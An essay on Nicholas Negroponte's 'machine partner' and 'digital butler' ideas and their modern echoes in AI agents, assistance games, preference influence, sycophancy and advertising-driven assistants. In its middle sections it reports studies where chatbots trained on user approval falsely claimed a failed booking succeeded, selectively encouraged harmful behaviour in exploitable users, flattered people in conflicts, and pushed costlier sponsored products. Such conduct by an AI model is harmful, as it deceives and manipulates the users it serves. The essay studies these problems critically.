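# Nicholas Negroponte's machine partner and digital butler, and the debate on delegating to AI assistants

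## What Negroponte proposed, from design partner to digital butler

Nicholas Negroponte trained as an architect and spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working on how people and computers interact. From the late 1960s he ran MIT's Architecture Machine Group with Leon Groisser, a professor of structures, and in 1985 he founded the MIT Media Lab, which made him famous. For most of that time he argued that a computer should get to know an individual person, infer what that person means, and act on it. In 1969 he pictured the computer as an architect's partner, and by the 1990s as a digital butler, a program that knows its user's habits, tastes and acquaintances and handles everyday tasks.

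The closest thing to that butler today is the AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) say such a system has four parts: the language model, the software around it that manages memory, tools and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that gives it authority. One system they cite, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so a person can ask it to fill in a form or order groceries. Alignment is researchers' term for the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

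The historian Molly Wright Steenson, who wrote part of her doctoral dissertation on Negroponte's group, has linked him to present-day AI through design and creative work. In the interview *Architectural intelligence and generativity* (Steenson, Gobbo and Claeys, 2025), she traces the notion of human–AI "symbiosis" from a 1960 paper by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider through Negroponte's books. In an earlier interview, *The relationship between AI and architecture is old enough* (Walsh, 2023), she places Negroponte's first book in the long history behind today's image and text generators. Neither interview connects him with alignment or personal agents, so a similarity between his proposals and a modern system is not evidence that he influenced it.

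### The 1969 case for a machine that learns

Negroponte was an assistant professor working on a book when he presented the idea to an audience of architecture teachers in *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*. He began by granting that computers were "formidable clerks", good at following exact instructions and taking over dull, repetitive work. But he thought the existing way of working was failing, and most computer-aided design of the day just sped it up. He expected that to make bad architecture more plentiful.

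Negroponte argued that architects could not handle large problems, which were too complex, and ignored small ones, which were too particular and, to the architects, trivial. He cited the architect John Eberhard's estimate that professional designers had a hand in fewer than one in twenty new American homes and less than 1 percent of the urban environment as a whole. These figures show how little professionals designed, but the article offers little evidence that they designed badly or that a machine would do better.

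The complaint about small problems mattered more for what came later. Negroponte wanted machines that could respond to the "tiny, individual, constantly changing bits of information" that distinguish one city-dweller from another. Nobody can write instructions for handling such information in advance, so the machine would have to learn.

Negroponte sketched how such a machine might work. One component would hold rules of thumb. It would start out more or less empty and acquire rules by working with the architect, borrowing at first from problems that looked similar. Another would store answers to subproblems that recur in every building, such as parking, elevators and plumbing. Repeated answers would become habits, which the machine would drop when they stopped working, and a "reward selector" would register what its teacher liked. Negroponte also wanted the machine to forget, because a new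 building technique can make bodies of knowledge obsolete. The machine would work around the clock in the office for one designer. A telephone line would connect it to a larger "parent machine" for extra computing power, reference material such as zoning laws, and contact with other architects and their machines.

Negroponte also wanted the machine to see. If everything it knew came from the designer, it would miss whatever the designer left out. If it could see, it could gather other information and so have "the potential to challenge and to question". He imagined a modest experiment in which the machine would look at ten block models, each a solution to a simple design problem, and then solve an eleventh problem in the style of the ten. He conceded that this would make it "more of a mannerist than a student".

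Negroponte's early term "machine partner" described a computer that works with one person in dialogue and learns from that person. It is a partner because it can question the person as well as obey. Steenson's essay *Misfits and architecture machines* quotes the strongest version of this idea, from Negroponte's 1970 book *The Architecture Machine*. He imagined a dialogue so intimate that only "mutual persuasion and compromise" would produce ideas, and the human would not be alone in deciding when the machine was relevant.

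The program the group actually built, URBAN5, took drawings and ordinary language as input, checked designs for conflicts, and tried to raise them at a suitable moment. According to Steenson, Negroponte judged it a failure because it could not adapt and its dialogue was too primitive. A few years later, in *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte (1975) called URBAN5 "the ultimate paternalist" and listed among its defects that it served the architect when it should have served the resident. Better learning would have fixed its inability to adapt but not this defect, because URBAN5 would still have learned the architect's wishes instead of the resident's.

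### The resident takes the architect's seat

Negroponte finished *Soft Architecture Machines* in 1972, and it was published in 1975. The machine's user in this book is someone who wants a house, rather than an architect. Negroponte had come to see the architect as an unnecessary middleman, and he proposed a "design amplifier" that would add technical skill to the resident's own intentions. He wrote that for his own house he needed "an understanding friend", preferably one who would share the risks.

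Negroponte judged whether such a relationship with a machine was possible by asking if he could have the same relationship with it that he had with Groisser. According to the preface, Groisser criticised without reserve, counterbalanced Negroponte's "wild fantasies" and got the group out of trouble when Negroponte was away. A machine that merely followed orders in fluent English would do none of these things. The test is demanding, but only Negroponte could say whether a machine had passed it, and he offered no procedure for finding out.

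Much of the book concerns how people who know each other well can communicate in few words. "What I mean to say is more important than what I actually say," Negroponte wrote. His best example is his son, who at a year and a half understood a question about brushing his teeth when his father asked it at 8:30 in the morning, standing in a towel after a shower. The boy would not have understood the same words if his father had greeted him with them at the door that evening. Most of the meaning came from the situation and their shared past. To make such inferences about someone, a computer needs a model of that particular person, and Negroponte thought it would also need a model of how the person saw the computer.

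Negroponte admitted that the group had worked on the design amplifier "very sporadically and without much success". The group's hardware had meanwhile surpassed his 1968 predictions, and he worried that the group spent its time on better operating systems and fancier graphics while avoiding the questions of how people make architecture and what makes up intelligence. Steenson's essay suggests that the group's computer was "perhaps a failure of its own success", which seems fair. The machine partner of these years was a proposal with some partial experiments, and nobody had shown that one could work.

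### From houses to information

Negroponte then moved away from architecture. More than fifty years after his group began, he told Axel in the interview *Nicholas Negroponte—Terms and Conditions* that participatory architecture had held the group's attention for only a couple of years, and that flexible housing had been a good way to experiment with their real aim, making computers easier to use. His account probably reflects some hindsight. In 1975 he had called an environment responsive to each individual a right as important as a good education, which suggests he saw it as more than a way to experiment with computers.

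Funding and institutional changes also moved the group's work in that direction. Steenson's *The Architecture Machine Group and The Media Lab* dates the group's founding to 1967, while the abstract of her talk *To the first machine that can appreciate the gesture* (Steenson, 2012) gives 1968. Defence research contracts came to supply most of its funds. *Live Blog* (Chang, 2013) records Steenson saying in a talk at MIT that the National Science Foundation turned down a 600-page proposal in 1977, just as military sponsors were moving from basic research towards command and control. The group's later projects put a person in an armchair surrounded by screens. One of them, the Aspen Movie Map, let that person "drive" through a Colorado town by joystick. In 1985 the group became part of the new Media Lab, for which Negroponte and MIT's former president Jerome Wiesner had spent seven years raising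 $40 million, with 40 corporations pledging research money. The "media" in the name referred to the merging of broadcasting, publishing and computing. Negroponte's imagined user was now less likely to be someone planning a house than someone facing more information than anyone could read.

### The butler

Most software of the period worked by direct manipulation, in which users control a computer step by step through visible, reversible actions, such as dragging a file into a folder. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman defended this approach because it keeps software comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Delegation means giving a person or machine a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. *CHI 97 Electronic Publications* (1997), from a conference on human–computer interaction, argues that untrained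 consumers would need to delegate some work because, under direct manipulation, the computer waits for detailed instructions and gives little help with complex tasks or with searches that may take an indefinite time. Negroponte favored delegation, and called a 1997 chapter "Agents: From Direct Manipulation to Delegation".

In his 1995 bestseller *Being Digital*, Negroponte compared the delegate to a well-trained English butler. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early forecasts about the internet, preserves the main passage. The butler, or "interface agent", answers the telephone, recognises the callers, interrupts its employer only when it should, and may tell a white lie on the employer's behalf. To do this, it must know about a process or field of interest, and about its user in relation to it: "your taste, your inclinations, your acquaintances".

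Negroponte also used news as an example. In a 1994 *Wired* column, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes at length, he argued that people want fewer bits. On a workday morning, a reader might gladly pay ten dollars for ten well-chosen pages of *The New York Times* but only one dollar for a hundred. An interface agent would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and assemble a personal summary. The value is in the selection, which depends entirely on how well the agent knows the reader.

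In another extract from *Being Digital* in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Negroponte predicted a collection of programs and appliances, each "pretty good at one thing" and very good at communicating with the others. He thought this much more likely than the popular picture of a "centralized omniscient Orwellian character". His worry about privacy also weighs against a single central agent. In a passage from the *Wired* column, included in the same database, he wrote that people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in the television set or the pocket, and rightly less comfortable with one out in the network. Enough butlers and maids had testified against their former employers, he wrote, to show that the most trusted agents know the most. Dividing the work among many programs protects privacy less than it might appear to, since programs that communicate very well can also pool their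 information.

### What changed between the partner and the butler

Each of these proposals involves a machine that models one individual. The 1969 machine learns from a specific designer, and the design amplifier learns from a specific resident. *Being Digital* compares the machine to a real estate agent who learns about a client from how well a succession of houses suits them. Negroponte thought no questionnaire or fixed profile could replace this process. In another passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that interfaces would therefore differ from person to person according to their interests, entertainment habits and social behaviour.

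However, he wanted the two machines to use their independence on different people. The early partner questions and criticises its own user, and sometimes prevails, while the butler screens outside callers and lies to them when necessary. Towards its employer the butler is tactful and well timed, and nothing in its job description corresponds to Groisser's unreserved criticism.

Negroponte's images of the partner and the butler overlapped. *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*, a report of one of his talks, describes him comparing agents to a married couple and, almost immediately afterward, to domestic staff. In the first example, a husband winks across a restaurant table, his wife smiles, and a single bit in each direction calls up paragraphs of shared memory. He had used husbands and wives to make the same point in 1975. He then turns to maids, secretaries, butlers,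 gardeners and drivers. He thus kept the partner as a model of how two parties can understand each other with very few words, but mostly dropped the idea that the partner might disagree.

The computer scientist Mark Weiser developed "ubiquitous computing", the idea that computers should recede into everyday surroundings, and he disliked the images of computers as partners or butlers. In his slides for *Ubiquitous Computing And Interface Agents*, Weiser (1992) quoted the English butler and called the human model for computers an appealing panacea "and so dangerous". He preferred computers that resembled eyeballs or hands, which people use without noticing. In *The World is not a Desktop*, he described the agent ideal as a computer like a human being, "only more obedient", and objected that even two people need a lot of time and attention to work together smoothly.

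In the section of *Being Digital* called *Digital Fables and Foibles*, Negroponte responded that ubiquitous computing and interface agents are "one and the same". He described future rooms that would sense who was in them, where the digital butler would decide whether to put a call through and the nearest doorknob might say, "Excuse me, madam." This addresses where the computer is, but not Weiser's complaint that a relationship with it demands attention, and a talking doorknob is close to a parody of what he was objecting to. The complaint also applies more to the partner than to the butler, because a colleague who argues takes up more of a person's attention than a servant who anticipates. That may be one reason the butler was easier to accept.

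## How the machine learns what a person wants, and how its questions can change the answer

In his 1975 book, Negroponte set out what a machine would need in order to anticipate what a particular person wants, as a servant might. Drawing on work with the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, he proposed that it hold three models, each with a different purpose: its model of the user, its model of the user's model of it, and its model of the user's model of its model of the user.

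The model of the user covers everything from sketching habits to attitudes toward architecture. It predicts what the person intends and fills in what the person leaves out. Negroponte proposed testing it by comparing the intention the machine anticipated with the person's actual intention a millisecond, an hour or a year later. The machine would say nothing at first, then begin to guess, and it would inevitably guess wrong at times, as people do when getting to know someone. He therefore held that the model could never be fail-safe, and that even hoping for this was "the wrong attitude".

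The machine's model of how the user models it helps it interpret what people leave unsaid. People usually omit only what they expect the listener to supply. Someone who sketches a door without mentioning the wall assumes that the machine will put the door in the wall. If the machine does so, it can also infer that this user expected it to know that. Negroponte thought this model could grow only when the machine's inferences matched what the user meant, so it would be least developed at the start, when the machine most needed it.

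The last model concerns what users think the machine thinks of them. A homeowner who believes the machine considers her thrifty will probably explain an expensive request at length and a cheap one hardly at all, and a machine that took this belief into account could interpret her silences. Without an experiment to support him, Negroponte suspected that this model would be crucial to learning about people, and he linked trust to how closely it matched the machine's model of the user.

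### Reading intentions from a pen

The group did build a partial version of the model of the user. HUNCH, its sketch-recognition program, took in drawings from a tablet that recorded the pen's position 200 times a second and its pressure up to fifty ounces. Other graphics programs made users specify each line exactly, but HUNCH kept every wobble because it might be meaningful, and treated speed and pressure as signs of purpose. It turned a square drawn quickly and sloppily into a true square, but kept the irregular sides and rounded corners of one drawn slowly, on the theory that the person had intended them.

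People may also draw slowly because they lack practice. Negroponte acknowledged that the settings depended heavily on the individual, and new users began with an exercise in which they drew figures faster and slower. Other guesses were harder to tune. An early version joined loose lines to nearby points so readily that window bars looked like starfish. When people went over a line again, they might be reinforcing it or correcting it.

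HUNCH had one good protection against its own mistakes, since it stored the original sketch unchanged and could always go back and reinterpret it. A person's wishes, unlike a sketch, may change when a program misreads them in conversation.

### The gerbils and the dining room

In 1970 the group showed SEEK, a machine that rearranged five hundred metal-plated cubes in a pen full of gerbils, at the Jewish Museum in New York. If the animals nudged a block slightly, SEEK straightened it. If they pushed it a long way, SEEK set it straight in its new place, on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there. Negroponte's caption describes the result as a changing architecture that reflected how the animals used the place. But knocking a block aside does not show where a gerbil wants it. SEEK treated the side effects of behaviour as preferences, and the gerbils had no way to correct it. Interviewing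 Negroponte (2019) in *Terms and Conditions*, Axel quoted Steenson's remark that SEEK "tended to kill the gerbils", which Negroponte did not address in his reply.

ARCHIT, a 1971 program by Huck Rorick, asked future residents directly what they wanted. In the exchange that Negroponte reprinted, the user says that Carol does most of the cooking. The program suggests putting the everyday dining area in the kitchen so that Carol will not be isolated, and asks whether the user agrees, which the user does. The user then says that the household wants formal dinners twelve times a year. The program asks the user to keep the earlier answers in mind and say whether the house needs a separate dining area, and the user says no.

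Negroponte wrote that the reader "should be appalled". In his view, the program had "browbeaten" the user out of a dining room and did not allow for the possibility that Carol might be quite happy in the kitchen away from everybody. We can't tell from the exchange how the user would have answered a plainer question, but a household that plans a formal dinner every month might well have wanted the room.

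Negroponte concluded that a machine should not open a dialogue with questions, because they "perforce flavor the answers". But elsewhere in the book he wrote that there is "nothing wrong with asking", for instance when a program cannot tell a floor plan from a vertical section. The two views are partly compatible, because the person who drew the plan already knows which it is, while someone asked about dining rooms may not have decided yet what they want. Negroponte never drew this distinction, though, and he also wanted his design amplifier to ask "telling and revealing questions" about how people live.

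His alternative was a program called SQUINT. The user would sketch their present home, and the program would work out which rooms connected to which, ignoring scale. Other programs could then generate different floor plans with the same connections for the user to comment on. This avoids an interrogation, but the plans themselves suggest answers, and people's present homes reflect what they could afford as well as what they wanted.

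The architect Yona Friedman, who introduced the book's chapter on participation, would have avoided the problem by having the machine learn nothing about the user. His "nonpaternalist" machine would only warn people of the likely consequences of each tentative choice, and they would do the learning. He thought a personality was harder to learn than the structure of the real world. Negroponte disagreed and wanted a learning period. Friedman's machine would not be wholly neutral either, since someone must choose which consequences it mentions.

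### Assistance games

The closest modern counterpart to Negroponte's scheme is the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being certain what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its general form. The paper relates the model to research on inferring goals from behaviour, on teaching and on economic incentives, so the comparison with Negroponte comes from outside the paper.

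The game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ and the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. A robot that sees someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. Because the shared reward depends on θ, which the robot does not know, the robot has a reason to watch and ask, and the human has a reason to teach.

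In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) build such a game from nested models that closely resemble Negroponte's, though they draw no link to him. A naive robot models a human who works as if alone. A teaching human models the naive robot and chooses actions to inform it. A "pragmatic" robot then models the teaching human, so it has a model of the person's model of its model of the person.

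Their block-building task shows why the extra levels matter. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the human wants one of two shapes. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, but for the other shape the next block must go at the side. Suppose the human wants the other shape, and the naive robot gives it a probability of 30 percent. The human puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would certainly do that, and someone who wanted an L would do it half the time, so the robot's estimate rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 percent. Because this is still below half, the robot finishes the L. A block on top would have made the robot more confident that the human wanted an L, so neither move prevents the wrong structure.

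The pragmatic robot assumes that a person who wanted an L, and knew how robots interpret moves, would have chosen the block on top, which is unambiguous. It therefore treats the side block as a signal for the other shape. This depends on people choosing their moves with the robot in mind, and other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who don't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control.

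Assistance games have also been applied to building houses, a task close to Negroponte's original subject, architecture. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they were building. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks. Each participant built the same house several times with different helpers and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale. This assistant scored 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating human helpers. But the participants were copying a blueprint displayed on the screen, so their goal was fixed and the assistant could not change it.

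### When the question changes the preference

An invented example shows when a machine in such a game should ask. The machine is 60 percent sure that a household wants an open kitchen. The right plan scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the machine guesses, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks a neutral question and gets a true answer, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. More generally, a guess made with confidence *p* has an expected score of 20*p* − 10, so the machine should ask unless it is more than 95 percent sure.

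Now suppose the machine asks the way ARCHIT did. Of 100 households, 60 want an open kitchen and 40 an enclosed one. The machine asks each household whether it wouldn't prefer an open kitchen, so that the cook is not left alone, and 30 of the 40 that wanted an enclosed kitchen say yes. It draws 90 open kitchens and 10 enclosed ones. All 100 plans match the answers, but only 70 match what the households wanted beforehand. The leading question scores 9 per household when judged by the answers, the same as the neutral one, but only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 3 when judged by what the households originally wanted.

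Much depends on why the 30 gave in. If they did so out of politeness and still want an enclosed kitchen, an assistance game can handle this in principle, because their answers are unreliable but their wishes have not changed. A machine with an accurate model of how people respond to pressure would assign the leading question a value of 3 and ask the neutral one instead.

If the 30 households now sincerely want open kitchens, a better model of people does not solve the problem. Each household has an earlier wish and a later one that the machine helped to produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so their model cannot represent this change.

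A machine that relies on people's answers may do better by asking leading questions. Suppose open kitchens please their owners slightly more, so that a correct open plan is worth 11. The neutral question then yields 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 9.6, and the leading one yields 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 9.9. Negroponte's test for the model of the user has the same weakness. If a machine correctly predicts what someone will want in a year, its model of them may be accurate, or it may have persuaded them to want it.

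*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics to cases where what a person wants can change. In its model, an action changes both the state of the world and θ, which covers the person's beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third step, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

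Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the system will act to keep him believing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether to count a person's earlier wishes, later wishes or some combination. They find that each either risks rewarding influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

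### Learning from the user's pleasure

The 1969 machine would have been open to this problem because its "reward selector" depended on the teacher, a designer or an inhabitant, showing happiness or disappointment. Negroponte saw that such a device could multiply bad architecture as easily as good, and warned against making it a "bootlicker of bad design". He thought it should probably observe goals as well as results. He also hoped for simulations that would test a design without the designer's knowledge, giving the machine a check that did not depend on pleasing anyone.

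Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

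In a therapy task, the researchers set up only 2 percent of the users to reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, often detected no change. Because the users were simulated, the experiment gives little idea of how often this happens in practice, but it shows that ordinary training on approval can cause it.

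Observing goals as well as results would expose the false booking, because the ticket's existence can be checked. It helps less when people want advice about their own conduct, where the evidence comes from real users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 leading models of the time 2,000 posts by people whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that judgment in 51 percent of cases.

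They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were again less willing to make amends after sycophantic answers. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective.

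A reward selector that learned from these participants' pleasure would have picked the flattering chatbot, and they would probably not have noticed. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Because it compared two chatbots with each other, part of the gap may have arisen because the franker chatbot persuaded people that they were at fault.

### Influence and manipulation

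One objection is that all advice influences people. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and note that influence may be the main reason to use a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Groisser's criticism was useful to Negroponte because it could change his mind, and a machine partner that never changed its user's wishes would be a poor critic.

Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence by comparing how a person's wishes develop when they use it with how those wishes would have developed if it had done nothing. This measure doesn't separate good influence from bad, and a rule against all influence would leave most assistants with little to do. They also propose a test called "unambiguous desirability", which a system passes only if every version of the person, before and after, would rate its conduct at least as highly as doing nothing. The leading question about kitchens fails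 because the 30 households, as they originally were, would count an open kitchen as a loss. But the test can reject honest information as well as pressure. If the machine had changed the households' minds by truthfully telling them that an enclosed kitchen would get no daylight, their earlier selves would still score the open kitchen as a loss.

It seems better to look at how the machine influences people. Manipulation changes what people believe, want or choose by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, while information and open persuasion give them something to weigh. The question about the lonely cook works mostly through guilt, and the fact about daylight does not. Designers could check for some of this by asking half the households a plain question and the other half a leading one. If 60 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second chose an open kitchen, the wording would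 account for the difference. This test would not detect a machine that stated only true facts but chose them to steer people.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that mathematics alone can settle whether a machine's influence on a person is welcome, since the same influence, described by the same numbers, can look welcome when the story around it changes. Negroponte had described this as a problem of manners. He said his machine would have to keep to "the thin line" between making suggestions and being a bully, but he gave no rule for deciding where that line was.

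## Whose interests a personal agent serves

A machine can learn what a person wants and still serve someone else's interests. Negroponte's 1975 case against architects was largely about the same danger in human middlemen.

Negroponte wrote that he had left architecture school believing he knew better than other people how they should live. If he had gone into practice, he would have imposed his values on clients as if they were expertise, with the best of intentions. He asked whether anyone can be an expert in goals and values, or only in the means of reaching them.

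Even an architect who tries to follow a client's wishes can get them wrong when turning them into a building. In a cartoon in the book, a Mr. Wright explains his idea to a builder who misunderstands it, so Mr. Wright has to climb through a window to reach his garden. In another, an architect has too many clients to hear them out properly, so he substitutes an idea that he likes, and the clients have to live in the result. Negroponte allowed that some distortion might be useful, since an architect can suggest goals that the client would never have thought of.

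He also complained that architects bear no risk. An architect who designs a bad house is "as innocent as the author of a bad novel", because his reputation depends on colleagues and observers who will never live in it.

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. An agent, who acts for another person (the principal), may have different interests and know more than the principal does. The architect may want a striking building that colleagues will admire, while the client wants a comfortable one and can't tell from the drawings whether it will be.

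A client usually loses out only when a seller pays the assistant's owner and the client can't see the alternatives. Suppose an assistant finds two equally good flights, one for $300 and one for $600, and the airline selling the $600 flight pays the assistant's owner $30 per booking. A traveller who sees only that flight spends an extra $300 so that the owner can earn $30. The payment makes little difference if the traveller sees both prices, and without it the owner has no reason to hide the cheaper flight.

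### A machine with no stake

Like an architect, Negroponte's design amplifier would have no stake in the finished house, and he concluded that it must therefore act purely as an extension of the resident. This seems odd just after his complaint about architects. The difference may be that an architect has other things to gain from the house, such as professional admiration, and a machine does not. That would make the amplifier neutral, but it still would not share the risks, as the friend he wanted for his own house would.

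He also saw a difficulty that he called a paradox. The amplifier would need intelligence to discuss a house with its future resident, but that intelligence might lead it to ascribe "meanings of its own" to what the resident said. It would then distort people's wishes as architects do, though it would gain nothing from doing so.

Negroponte tried to resolve the paradox with an idea from teaching. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert had children program a computer in a simple language called LOGO, for example to draw a polygon, and learn from what went wrong. Negroponte wanted residents to learn about design similarly, by playing with it. They would judge what was good, and the amplifier would handle technical matters such as heat and structural loads. He admitted that this division of labour contradicted his earlier positions. It also doesn't remove the paradox, because a machine has to understand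 what someone is trying to do before it can tell which technical facts matter.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt analyzes AI agents using principal–agent theory and the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. He finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Even without such interests, they can fail people, as Negroponte's amplifier can, because instructions leave so much out. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which platform to use, which customers to approach or what methods are acceptable. Agency law expects a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably, and sometimes to ask for clarification.

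Economists describe such instructions as incomplete contracts. Nobody can write a complete contract, which *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) defines as one that would align the agent's behaviour with the principal's objectives in every possible state of the world. Kolt counts work on this problem by computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield among the most important earlier contributions. They argue that contracts between people work anyway because law and culture supply the missing terms, and that AI systems need to learn to fill gaps in the same way. For example, most builders would give a house a door to its garden even if nobody mentioned it. On this view, Negroponte's amplifier would have to add some meanings that the resident never stated, and the danger lies in the source of those meanings.

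Agency law doesn't leave that choice entirely to the agent. Kolt explains that a duty of loyalty forbids human agents to profit from deals they make for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. He writes that AI agents do not show this loyalty by default, which he finds unsurprising because private companies build the most advanced ones for profit. A company that runs a machine like Negroponte's has a stake in the outcome, even though the machine itself has none.

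### Who pays the butler

In 2024 the internet scholar David Karpf, in *On AI agents*, asked how digital butlers were "supposed to get paid". He recalled that Negroponte and the Media Lab had promised software agents in the early 1990s. People got personalised software, but Facebook's software kept them on Facebook and Amazon's sold them more products. Karpf called these programs "digital sales associates" and thought they had won because they were more profitable.

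Money is probably only part of the explanation. Karpf says the technical obstacles were comparatively small even 30 years ago. That is hard to believe for his own example, planning a five-year-old's dragon-themed birthday party from a spoken request, which no program of the 1990s could have done at any price. His argument better explains why companies used what they learned about people to sell them things.

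John Brockman had made a similar point to the Media Lab researcher Pattie Maes in a 1990s interview for Edge, his online magazine. Unless users controlled their own agents, he said, they would end up with the agent of a search engine company or a bookseller, and lose their privacy to it. Maes replied that the information would belong to the user alone. She pointed to a proposed standard, backed by Firefly and Netscape and later Microsoft, under which the browser would store a personal profile and the user would decide which sites could see which parts. Such a standard would address the privacy worry if companies adopted it, but it would not stop a bookseller's agent from recommending the books that earn the bookseller most.

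Karpf thought that either someone would subsidise the butlers, for instance by reselling data about their users, or most people would be unable to afford them. He expected agents to become a luxury for "the business class lounge set", if companies managed to develop them at all.

The luxury forecast has turned out wrong for chatbots. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and a free tier supported by advertising. Most users do not subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI figures from earlier in 2026 of over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 18 users.

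Advertising is growing quickly but does not yet pay for much of this. In August 2026, less than 200 days after its launch, OpenAI's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Jeong (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, put that at 2.5 percent of the company's revenue. The $1 billion comes to roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the rate reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, but questioned whether a holiday peak would last. Karpf's suspicion that people were enjoying a "free trial period" therefore remains plausible. The user figures cover everyone who asks ChatGPT a question, and don't show how many people let an agent do tasks like booking the party room and ordering the cake.

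One of Karpf's readers suggested that the agent's owner could also make money by taking a percentage of everything the agent bought or a cut from each vendor. Under the duty of loyalty that Kolt describes, a human party planner could not secretly accept money from the baker. An open fee added to the bill would be easier to defend because the parents would know about it, though the owner would still earn more from a more expensive party.

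Jeong reports that OpenAI shows its advertisements separately and says they do not affect ChatGPT's answers. Experiments suggest what could happen if a company mixed advertising into the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up a test of 23 leading models, each acting as a chat assistant whose operator gently steered it towards sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The new study tested four short additions that users could make to their requests. The most effective cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI.

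The most effective addition asks for a table, probably because a table puts the prices side by side and the traveller no longer depends on the assistant's summary. But the operator's interests stay the same, and a traveller who doesn't suspect them has no reason to ask for a table. The experiment shows that models will favour a sponsor when told to, but it did not measure how often companies give such instructions.

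Many people may not think to question the advice, particularly when it sounds personal. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers to questions about products. When ChatGPT recommended something, it stated a first-person preference 79 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for Google's Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the question, so the stated preferences were not stable. The researchers did not find that advertisers had paid for the recommendations.

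A company that offers a free version with advertisements and a paid version without them has a further conflict of interest. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a more capable assistant better understands what people need, which helps both the user and the advertiser. But if the free version is too good, fewer people will pay to avoid the advertisements. The company may therefore gain by making the free assistant somewhat worse than it could be.

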